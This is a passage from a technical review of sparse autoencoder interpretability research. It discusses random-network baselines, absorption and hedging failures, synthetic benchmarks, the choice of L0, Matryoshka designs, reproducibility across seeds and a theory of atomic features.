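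A good automated score is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the concept. The interventions on the Arabic latent are better evidence, because we would not expect a network with random weights to make Arabic characters more likely after Arabic text.

The same problem affects other ways of studying neural networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using standard statistics, they found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for the number that would look significant by chance.

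The paper lists similar false positives from random neural networks and adds one from a random version of the language model BERT. The random model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews appeared to contain information about whether each review was positive. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes some such results, but it does not help when an effect is well above chance and no larger than it would be in a random network.

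*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends using random networks as a standard baseline. Researchers can also randomise one part of a network, or compare the trained network with an earlier checkpoint. For a sparse autoencoder, these comparisons could show whether a latent's concept was already present in the token embeddings, and when during training it appeared.

### Autoencoders with random parts

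In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. They trained four versions on Gemma-2-2B, each with 73,728 latents. The first was an ordinary autoencoder. In the second, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, so training could change when a latent fired but not its direction. In the third, the encoder weights stayed random, and training could adjust only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents fired. The fourth, which they called soft-frozen, let the decoder directions move but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

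The table gives results for two tests at an L0 of 160. The first measures what share of the variation in the activations the autoencoder reconstructs. The second tests whether swapping latents can change one fact without disturbing others. For example, researchers might transfer some latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris", hoping the model will place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French.

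| Autoencoder | Variation reconstructed (JumpReLU) | Fact-editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version also did almost as well on automated interpretability, where a language model used each latent's description to predict whether the latent would fire on a passage. The predictions were 88% accurate for the soft-frozen version and 90% accurate for the fully trained version.

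Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such tests cannot show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. That seems right, but the soft-frozen version is not very random. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point. Training can therefore still turn latents substantially towards useful directions, and it can also adjust the encoder freely.

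The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse on both measures in the table. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Even that share is striking, since training had set how strong an input those latents needed but not what they responded to. In one test, which measured how well the single best latent identifies a given concept, the version with a frozen decoder matched the fully trained one at 70% accuracy. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

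Noise in the tests is part of the problem. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the same evaluations five times on a single autoencoder, changing only the random seed. On his automated interpretability test, two scores had to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. If the same threshold applied to the slightly different test that Korznikov and colleagues used, the gap between 0.90 and 0.88 would barely exceed it.

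Chanin also tracked four deliberately different autoencoders through training. Scores on two widely used measures, which test whether removing selected latents removes one concept and leaves others intact, got worse with more training at some settings. Reconstruction error separated the autoencoders more clearly than any other measure. A failure to tell trained latents from partly random ones may therefore be due as much to the tests as to the latents.

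### Finding and steering known concepts

If latents correspond to single concepts, they should help with tasks that involve those concepts, such as probing. Probing means training a simple classifier on a model's activations to detect something, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers that used latents with five standard methods that used the activations directly. They collected 113 datasets and ran most tests on Gemma-2-9B.

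For each dataset, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, both with and without latent-based classifiers among the options. With plenty of training data, a latent-based classifier did best on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including these classifiers slightly lowered average test performance. The researchers had expected latents to help more when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, but found no meaningful improvement in any of these cases. Latent-based classifiers also often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test text differed from the training text.

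This does not mean that the latents were polysemantic. In one task, researchers trained the classifier to detect the phrase "living room", then tested it on text in a different language. Its eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved performance on the new text. The dictionary had a suitable latent, but the selection procedure had also picked irrelevant ones that happened to fit the training examples.

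Individual latents often detect concepts fairly well. On a version of this test with the same number of datasets, Chanin found that average accuracy was 76% with a single latent and 80% with five. But a concept that matters to a researcher may have no latent of its own or be split among many. Classifiers that use all the activations can still detect it.

Another task is steering, in which researchers change a model's activations to make it write about a chosen concept. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, found that even simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that autoencoders can steer better than this result suggests. When they used a supervised method to select and label the latents, steering came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique. The original latents may therefore have been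 better than their labels.

However, supervised selection requires labelled examples, and sparse autoencoders are appealing partly because they can be trained without them. Steering also tests only how a latent affects the output. A latent might detect a concept well but produce it poorly, because its encoder and decoder directions can be quite different.

In 2025, Peng and colleagues responded to these negative results by arguing that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Probing and steering benchmarks start with a named concept, so they give other methods the information that an autoencoder is supposed to supply. The Arabic latent is an example of such a discovery, since looking at neurons would not have suggested that it existed.

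This is a reasonable defence, but an autoencoder still has to outperform other methods of discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find mislabelled data and misleading patterns in datasets, tasks where nobody specifies the concept in advance. The latents looked promising at first, but simple methods without autoencoders achieved similar results.

### Readable latents with unreadable connections

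Researchers also want to know how latents combine to produce a model's behaviour. If one unit writes to the residual stream along a direction $w$ and another reads from it along a direction $r$, the strength of their direct connection is $w \cdot r$. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call this a virtual weight in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. If both units have clear meanings, we might hope to read the computation from these weights.

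Superposition makes it difficult to tell whether a feature responds to a single concept. Turner and colleagues studied a one-layer model at Anthropic with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. Among 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions, the closest one to any given direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 by chance. Some pairs of units will therefore have sizeable connections that serve no purpose.

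For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Both ends of this connection are ordinary tokens with obvious meanings, so a better dictionary would not remove it. The connection persists because other parts of the model outweigh it, and it has hardly any effect on the final probabilities.

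To identify such interference weights, Turner and colleagues estimated how much each virtual weight changed the model's predictions, which they call its effectiveness. For a smaller sample of weights, they also measured how much removing each one raised the loss. Sorting the connections from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and put "T" and "E" at the top.

The units of a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input, had similar problems. The largest connections of a unit for Chinese text made sense, favouring pieces of Chinese characters. But a unit that fired mainly on the ends of French and other European words had its largest connections to Arabic-script tokens, and these connections were useless or harmful.

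Even a connection with a real effect can be misleading when considered alone. Another unit fired on line breaks in repetitive computer code. Its largest positive inputs came from a token's position in the text, which suggested that it counted tokens, but inputs arriving through attention almost exactly cancelled them. The most important inputs were negative ones from spaces and similar tokens, which stopped the unit from firing on those tokens in the same kind of code.

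Writing out every connection turned a model with 2.9 million parameters into a list of about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70% with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, so most connections hardly matter, but the rest are still far too many to read. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, and keeping 99% would take about 45 million.

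They acknowledge that several of their transcoder's units were polysemantic, and suspect that a different set of units would give a sparser description. For example, the model might compute with parts of speech or languages. One connection between such groups could then replace thousands between individual tokens. Testing latents one at a time would not reveal this, because each individual token is already easy to interpret.

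## Tests on synthetic data where the true features are known

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that without one, it is impossible to evaluate whether a sparse autoencoder has recovered those features. Researchers can instead make up a list of features, build artificial activations from them and check whether a sparse autoencoder recovers them.

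### Building and scoring a test

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) describe the most detailed test of this kind in *SynthSAEBench*. They chose 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space as the features and gave each a firing rate, from 40% of samples for the most common to 0.05% for the rarest. They arranged about two thirds of the features in trees, where a specific feature can fire only if its more general parent does, as "dog" implies "animal". Features with the same parent cannot fire together, and all the features have weak random correlations.

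To make each activation vector, a program randomly selects which features fire, gives each a random strength and takes the weighted sum of their directions. On average, about 34 features fire per vector. The autoencoder trains on 200 million of these vectors without access to the directions or to which features fired.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then score the latents in two main ways. The first pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total cosine similarity, and reports the average similarity. The second treats each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction is closest to its own. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which that feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, and the F1 score combines the two:

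$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The two scores can differ for the same latent. A latent with exactly the right direction that fires on only 60 of its feature's 100 occurrences, and never when the feature is absent, has a cosine similarity of 1 but an F1 score of 0.75.

Synthetic data can also show whether the benchmarks used on real models measure autoencoder quality. Chanin compared several of these benchmarks with the true quality of autoencoders trained on the *SynthSAEBench* data. One benchmark tests whether removing latents can remove a misleading association. It ranked better autoencoders lower when it removed many latents at once. Researchers cannot check automated interpretability this way, because artificial features have no text to describe.

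### Absorption

Suppose a model has one direction for "starts with S" and a perpendicular one for the word "short". The activation vector is (1, 1) on "short" and (1, 0) on other words that start with S. Let "short" make up 2% of inputs and the other S words 8%. The table compares two dictionaries, each with two latents.

| Dictionary | Active on other S words | Active on "short" | Average L0 | Reconstruction error |
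|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Latent 1 | Latents 1 and 2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| With absorption | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | 0.10 | 0 |

In the second dictionary, latent 1 has encoder weights of (1, −1), so its activation is 0 on "short" and 1 on other S words. Latent 2 detects "short", but its decoder direction points along (1, 1), so it supplies both features by itself. If decoder directions have length 1, the L1 penalty also falls, from 0.12 times its coefficient to about 0.11 times. Someone reading the text that activates latent 1 would probably label it "starts with S" and not notice that "short" is missing.

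Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure in *A is for Absorption*. They proved that, in a set-up like this one, every step from the correct dictionary towards the absorbed one lowers the sparsity penalty without affecting reconstruction. They also trained an autoencoder with four latents on four artificial features. It recovered all four when they fired independently. When one feature could fire only alongside a second, more general feature, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

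Absorption can occur even when the features form an imperfect hierarchy. With the general feature absent from 5% of the specific feature's occurrences, the general latent fired at only 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. Varying the general feature's strength also led to partial absorption, with the latent firing weakly in some cases and not at all in others.

To look for absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words, which anyone can check. They trained a logistic regression classifier for each letter on activations from Gemma-2-2B, then compared the classifiers with the latents in Google's public autoencoders. One latent responded to words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but did not fire on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter. A latent for "short" fired instead. It was about a fifth as similar to the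 classifier's "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

Removing the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. But when Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. This is strong evidence that the latent had taken over the first-letter information, though the test uses the classifier's direction in place of the true one, which is unknown.

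Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. They probably undercounted, because they counted only cases where the main latents did not fire at all and one other latent had by far the largest effect. Absorption may also explain why the Arabic-script latent in Anthropic's one-layer model did not fire on the prefix "al-", while a second Arabic latent did.

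### Hedging

Unlike absorption, which happens when the dictionary has a latent for each feature, hedging happens when it has too few latents. In the earlier example of hedging, the second feature never appeared without the first, but other relationships between features also cause hedging.

Suppose a latent detects feature 1 perfectly and feature 2 has no latent. The autoencoder then knows only whether feature 1 is present, and the squared error is lowest if the reconstruction contains the average amount of feature 2 in each case. The decoder's constant vector supplies the average for when feature 1 is absent. The latent has to supply the difference when feature 1 is present, so if both features have a strength of 1, its direction contains this much of feature 2:

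$$P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1).$$

This formula is not in *Feature Hedging*, but it predicts the main results of the single-latent experiments there.

| Relationship | Feature 2's rate when 1 is present | Feature 2's rate when 1 is absent | Amount of feature 2 mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Feature 2 requires feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
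| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

In training, Chanin and colleagues found no mixing in the independent case and mixing with the predicted sign in the other three. A strong enough L1 penalty prevented mixing when the features were positively correlated, because a latent that contained some of feature 2 also fired on feature 2 alone. The penalty did not help when the correlation was negative, where mixing does not make the latent fire more often. An autoencoder with one latent per feature recovered the features correctly under both kinds of correlation.

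Chanin and colleagues also tested a single case in Gemma-2-2B by adding one latent to a trained dictionary of 8,192 and continuing training. The new latent responded to CSS files (which set a web page's appearance) in HTML code. Of the old latents, the one that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to such files. We would expect this if the old latent had been compensating for the missing one.

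Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but gives absorption more opportunities, so researchers cannot avoid both just by choosing the right size.

### The wrong number of active latents

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents may be active at once. Suppose perpendicular features A and B each occur alone on 10% of inputs and together on another 10%, always with a strength of 1. If the autoencoder can use only one latent at a time, the correct dictionary reconstructs A alone and B alone perfectly but misses one feature when both are present, so its average squared error is 0.10. Tilting B's latent 32 degrees towards A lowers the error to about 0.04, because the reconstruction of the pair improves by more than the reconstruction of B alone worsens. Even a very small tilt lowers the error, so training that started at the correct dictionary would move away from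 it.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) proved a general version of this result: when L0 is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the squared error. They tested this on 50 perpendicular features, about 11 of which were active at a time. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0.

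Researchers often evaluate new autoencoder designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. At an L0 of 5, they would choose a dictionary with no correct latents over a perfect one.

Setting L0 too high was less harmful than setting it too low. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct. An autoencoder that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually came down to 11 recovered the features, whereas one that started at 2 and went up to 11 still had many incorrect latents at the end of training.

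The correct L0 is harder to determine for a language model. In the artificial data, the latents' directions overlapped least at the correct L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured this overlap in autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers that used a few latents also worked best at roughly that L0. They concluded that most public autoencoders, many of which have an L0 below 100, are too sparse.

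That conclusion seems too general. In *A is for Absorption*, the best first-letter latents in Gemma-2-2B came from autoencoders with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The two studies used different autoencoders, but different concepts may also need different L0s. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves saw signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

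### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss to discourage absorption. In their design, named after Russian nesting dolls, the first 128 latents might have to reconstruct the activations alone, then the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the reconstruction loss is

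$$\sum_m \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2.$$

In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only latent 1. If latent 1 fires on "short", it reconstructs one of the two features and leaves an error of 1, and if it does not fire, the error is 2. Absorption therefore doubles the smallest dictionary's average error from 0.02 to 0.04 but does not change the full dictionary's error.

Bussmann and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder and a Matryoshka autoencoder on artificial features arranged in a tree. The ordinary autoencoder's general latents stopped firing whenever a more specific feature was present, but the Matryoshka autoencoder's kept firing. They also found absorption in ordinary autoencoders for a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". The corresponding latent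 in a dictionary of 1,000 did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent.

On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka design had much less absorption than ordinary autoencoders at the same L0. It reconstructed activations slightly less well and took somewhat longer to train.

Hedging also gets worse, because the inner dictionaries are narrow. In the "short" example, tilting latent 1 about 13 degrees towards "short" lowers the smallest dictionary's error from 0.020 to 0.015. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss, so that hedging and absorption would partly cancel. In one artificial example, a weight of 0.25 produced nearly perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores, although Chanin later found one of those benchmarks unreliable. No single set of weights can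 balance hedging and absorption for every feature.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that nested training does not guarantee an autoencoder will learn the same useful features in every run or at every L0.

### Current recovery scores

For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder with 4,096 latents each, at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best on both scores, with a maximum F1 of about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed similarly in both recovery and reconstruction. Raising L0 generally increased recall and reduced precision.

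Logistic regression classifiers trained on the true feature labels reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contained the information needed to detect the features. The comparison is inexact because an autoencoder's F1 is averaged over its latents, each scored on the feature it matches best, while the classifiers' F1 is averaged over the 4,096 most common features. The autoencoders also had to find the features without labels.

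Matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. It chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more by reducing the number of dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse. It appeared to fit the activations by using accidental overlaps between directions. This adds to the doubts about replacing the simple encoder with a more powerful one, at least if the dictionary is trained along with it.

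Every feature in these tests is a single direction, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem lies in the autoencoders and their training, not in the assumption that features are directions. This is right for the synthetic data, where a true basis exists by construction and the training loss can still favour a different dictionary. Mixed latents in a language model are therefore weak evidence that the model has no true basis, and a dictionary with excellent reconstruction and sparsity may not be the true one.

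Part of the shortfall comes from the benchmark's design, because 4,096 latents cannot represent 16,384 features separately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately made the dictionary too small because they assumed that real dictionaries are too.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about small dictionaries in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They proved that if activations are sparse sums of true features, a dictionary that is too small can still approximately recover the most prevalent ones. This requires that the sparsity limit is right, the error is close to the lowest possible, and no two features always occur together. They extended the result to feature hierarchies, which implies that general features lost as a dictionary grows should return once it is large enough.

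This does not necessarily contradict the work on hedging, because approximate recovery allows some mixing. A latent tilted 17 degrees away from its feature still has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with it. Such a latent might be easy to label correctly, but its small component of another concept could matter if researchers amplified the latent to steer the model.

### From synthetic data to language models

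Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe *SynthSAEBench* as a lower bound, because an autoencoder that fails when its assumptions are true is very unlikely to work on a real model. But real activations could be easier in some ways. The benchmark's directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2B, and nobody knows whether that model has anywhere near that many. The strength of the correlations and the shape of the trees are also guesses.

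The benchmark reproduces several patterns from real models. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders recover features well but reconstruct activations poorly, and supervised classifiers outperform latents. This makes the benchmark more credible for comparing designs, although other artificial data might reproduce the same patterns. The evidence is also not fully independent, because David Chanin co-wrote both the benchmark and the main studies of absorption, hedging and incorrect L0.

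The evidence that these failures also occur in language models is strongest for absorption, because removing the "short" latent directly affected how Gemma-2-2B spelled the word. For hedging, old latents change when new ones are added, as the theory predicts. The evidence for the claim about L0 is indirect, because the true number of active features in a language model is unknown and may not be well defined.

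Synthetic tests are least informative about whether a language model has a true feature basis, because they assume one. They also represent every feature as a single direction of adjustable strength. If a real model represents some concepts in other ways, an autoencoder could score perfectly on these tests and still split those concepts into several features.

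## Whether theory and repeated training point to one set of features

Synthetic tests require assuming a true feature basis, but training several autoencoders on the same real model can provide evidence about whether that model has one. If a model builds its activations from a definite set of directions, autoencoders with different random starting weights, sizes or training text should tend to find the same directions. Nelson and colleagues point out that if two autoencoders find different directions, they cannot both correctly describe how the model works.

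### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. The researchers then matched the two sets of latents one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

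Only 42% of the latents were shared. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents for an MLP in the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Most pairs were either very similar or almost unrelated.

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M to see whether the missing latents would appear in other runs. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell more slowly with each extra run, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that keeps falling towards zero.

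The unmatched latents were harder to describe on average, but many had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly accurately where it fired. The closest latent in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10, so a researcher who trained only that autoencoder would not have found this feature.

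Two latents that meet the similarity threshold of 0.7 are at most about 46 degrees apart. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so matches at this level are not due to chance. But shared latents do not necessarily represent the same concept. A latent that points halfway between two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 to each of them, so a latent for French legal text could count as a match for a latent for French.

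### Which latents reappear

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how reliably each latent reappears when training is repeated. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on GPT-2's residual stream, changing only the starting weights. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

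The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (at most 5%). This is much more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the dictionaries were smaller and the encoder directions did not have to match.

The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They were also more likely to respond to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in the automated descriptions of 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. To compare their importance, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which roughly offset the difference in how often they fired. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. Different runs therefore share most of what matters for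 predicting text, even though many of their individual latents differ.

Many of the disagreements between runs may be about how to divide a region of the activation space. The unstable latents effectively occupied about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, while the stable ones occupied about 615 to 620. The main directions of the unstable latents' region in one run also described the unstable latents of other runs well.

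To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 80 features with unrestricted directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 unrestricted features in almost every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although they lay in similar low-dimensional regions across runs.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than this example suggests. A region of 450 dimensions takes up more than half the space, so two such regions would overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that other causes may explain some of the unstable latents.

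When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same text on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, even though automated descriptions of the latents could still score highly. This suggests that the stable latents reflect something GPT-2 learned. It also shows that agreement between runs can detect a difference between trained and untrained networks that interpretability scores may miss.

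### Splitting and combining as dictionaries grow

Changing the number of latents changes what they represent. In a larger dictionary, several specific latents often replace a general one, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found that one base64 latent in a small dictionary split into three in a larger one, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

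Splitting is compatible with a true basis if the smaller dictionary lacked room for the details. It is harder to reconcile with one if larger dictionaries also merge features that smaller ones kept apart. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for both splitting and merging. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if none of its units can be broken down into smaller ones.

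"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests for completeness with a method called stitching, which moves latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. The autoencoders were trained on GPT-2 and had 768 to 98,304 latents. If adding a latent lowered the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction error, the latent had supplied missing information. If it raised the error, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information, so adding the latent counted it twice. In that case, the method replaces the old latents with the similar new ones.

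Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size, and latents like these tended to lower the error. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, which we would expect whether or not a true basis exists.

The evidence of merging is a more direct challenge. Some latents in larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one. As in the example of French legal text, the incentive is sparsity. In Leask and colleagues' example, a larger dictionary can become sparser by having one latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square".

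To test whether real latents are combinations, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their dictionaries. This meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four to rebuild each direction. It divided a latent for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The units also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Given only descriptions of the units active for a latent, GPT-4o mini picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

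However, the meta-SAE reconstructed only 55% of the variation in the directions. The other 45% could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A language model might also give related concepts overlapping directions, so "Einstein" could be a separate feature and still partly resemble "scientist". The experiment shows that large dictionaries contain shared, interpretable components, but not that the language model computes with those components instead of with "Einstein".

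Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size is likely to produce canonical units, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They left open whether such units exist.

### More training data

Seeds and sizes might matter less if autoencoders had more data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares autoencoders trained on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The autoencoders trained on less data often reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, but they did not learn the same latents.

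For BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's rule rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the share rose from 28% to 47%. More data therefore makes latents more reproducible even after reconstruction has nearly stopped improving, so good reconstruction is a poor sign that the latents have settled.

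These comparisons may overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of the three matched pairs the paper describes, the latents have the same index in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless the autoencoders had started from the same random weights.

Training on more data also doesn't seem to eliminate the effect of the random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

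### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that this variation is compatible with a true feature basis. They start with a postulate that states the idea mathematically. Let $f(x)$ be the vector that a model produces for a text $x$. For every text,

$$f(x) = A\,z(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i.$$

The $M$ columns of $A$ are fixed directions, and $z_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is never negative. At most $K$ features are active on any text. There can be many more features than dimensions, but their directions must be distinct enough that

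$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma \|v\|$$

for some positive constant $\gamma$ and every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. This guarantees that different sparse sets of strengths never produce the same vector. If they did, the difference between them would have at most $2K$ nonzero entries, and $A$ would turn it into zero.

Peng and colleagues call the features in the postulate atomic because of a uniqueness theorem. Suppose a competing dictionary reproduces every vector exactly, using $m$ directions of which at most $k$ are active, and meets the same condition on distinctness. It must be the original dictionary, apart from the order of its features, in any of three cases:

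- it uses fewer active features ($k < K$);
- it has fewer features in total and less than twice as many active ($m < M$ and $k < 2K$);
- it has the same total and the same maximum number active ($m = M$ and $k = K$).

The theorem also requires the features to be "rich". Every set of $K$ features must occur together in some texts, and their strengths must vary enough that the combinations of strengths do not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional spaces.

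The example of French legal text shows why the strengths have to vary. If "French" and "legal text" are each either present or absent, a single latent can stand for the pair. But if their strengths are 2 and 1 in one text and 1 and 3 in another, a combined latent cannot reproduce the activations for both texts exactly, because it always supplies the two directions in the same ratio. The same is true of a latent for "blue square" if colours and shapes vary in strength.

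Individual directions can be identified because features appear in varied combinations. Texts with only features A and B produce vectors in one plane, and texts with only A and C produce vectors in another. The two planes normally meet in a single line, the direction of A. If A never appeared without B, there would be no second plane to separate A's direction from B's.

Real text cannot strictly satisfy the richness condition. There are about $10^{80}$ ways to choose 32 features from 4,096, and some features cannot occur without others, since every text about dogs is also about animals. The theorem also requires exact reconstruction, which sparse autoencoders do not achieve, and it does not rule out larger dictionaries with at least as many active features as the original. The theorem shows that a true basis could be unique under strong conditions, but not that language models have one. Peng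 and colleagues note that one might treat such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the postulate.

Their recovery principle, the result mentioned earlier about dictionaries that are too small, is closer to what autoencoders do because it allows some error. Number the features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of texts on which feature $i$ is active. The total frequency of all the features beyond the first $m$ is

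$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j.$$

A dictionary with $m$ latents then approximately recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where the constant $C$ depends on how accurate the recovery has to be, but not on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and more features meet the condition. Two dictionaries can therefore differ greatly in their rare latents while sharing their common ones. Besides the conditions given earlier, this theorem requires the strengths to vary enough, but it does not need every combination of features to occur.

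The guarantee covers few features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^2$, for example, it applies to at most about $\sqrt{m}$ features in a dictionary of $m$, or 64 of 4,096. Peng and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered a much larger share in simulations, so they can probably recover more features than the theorem guarantees.

A further theorem covers hierarchies, where a specific feature never appears without a general one. In this case the directions are not unique. If feature 1 is "animal" and feature 2 is "dog", then for any number $\lambda$,

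$$z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = (z_1 + \lambda z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_2 - \lambda a_1).$$

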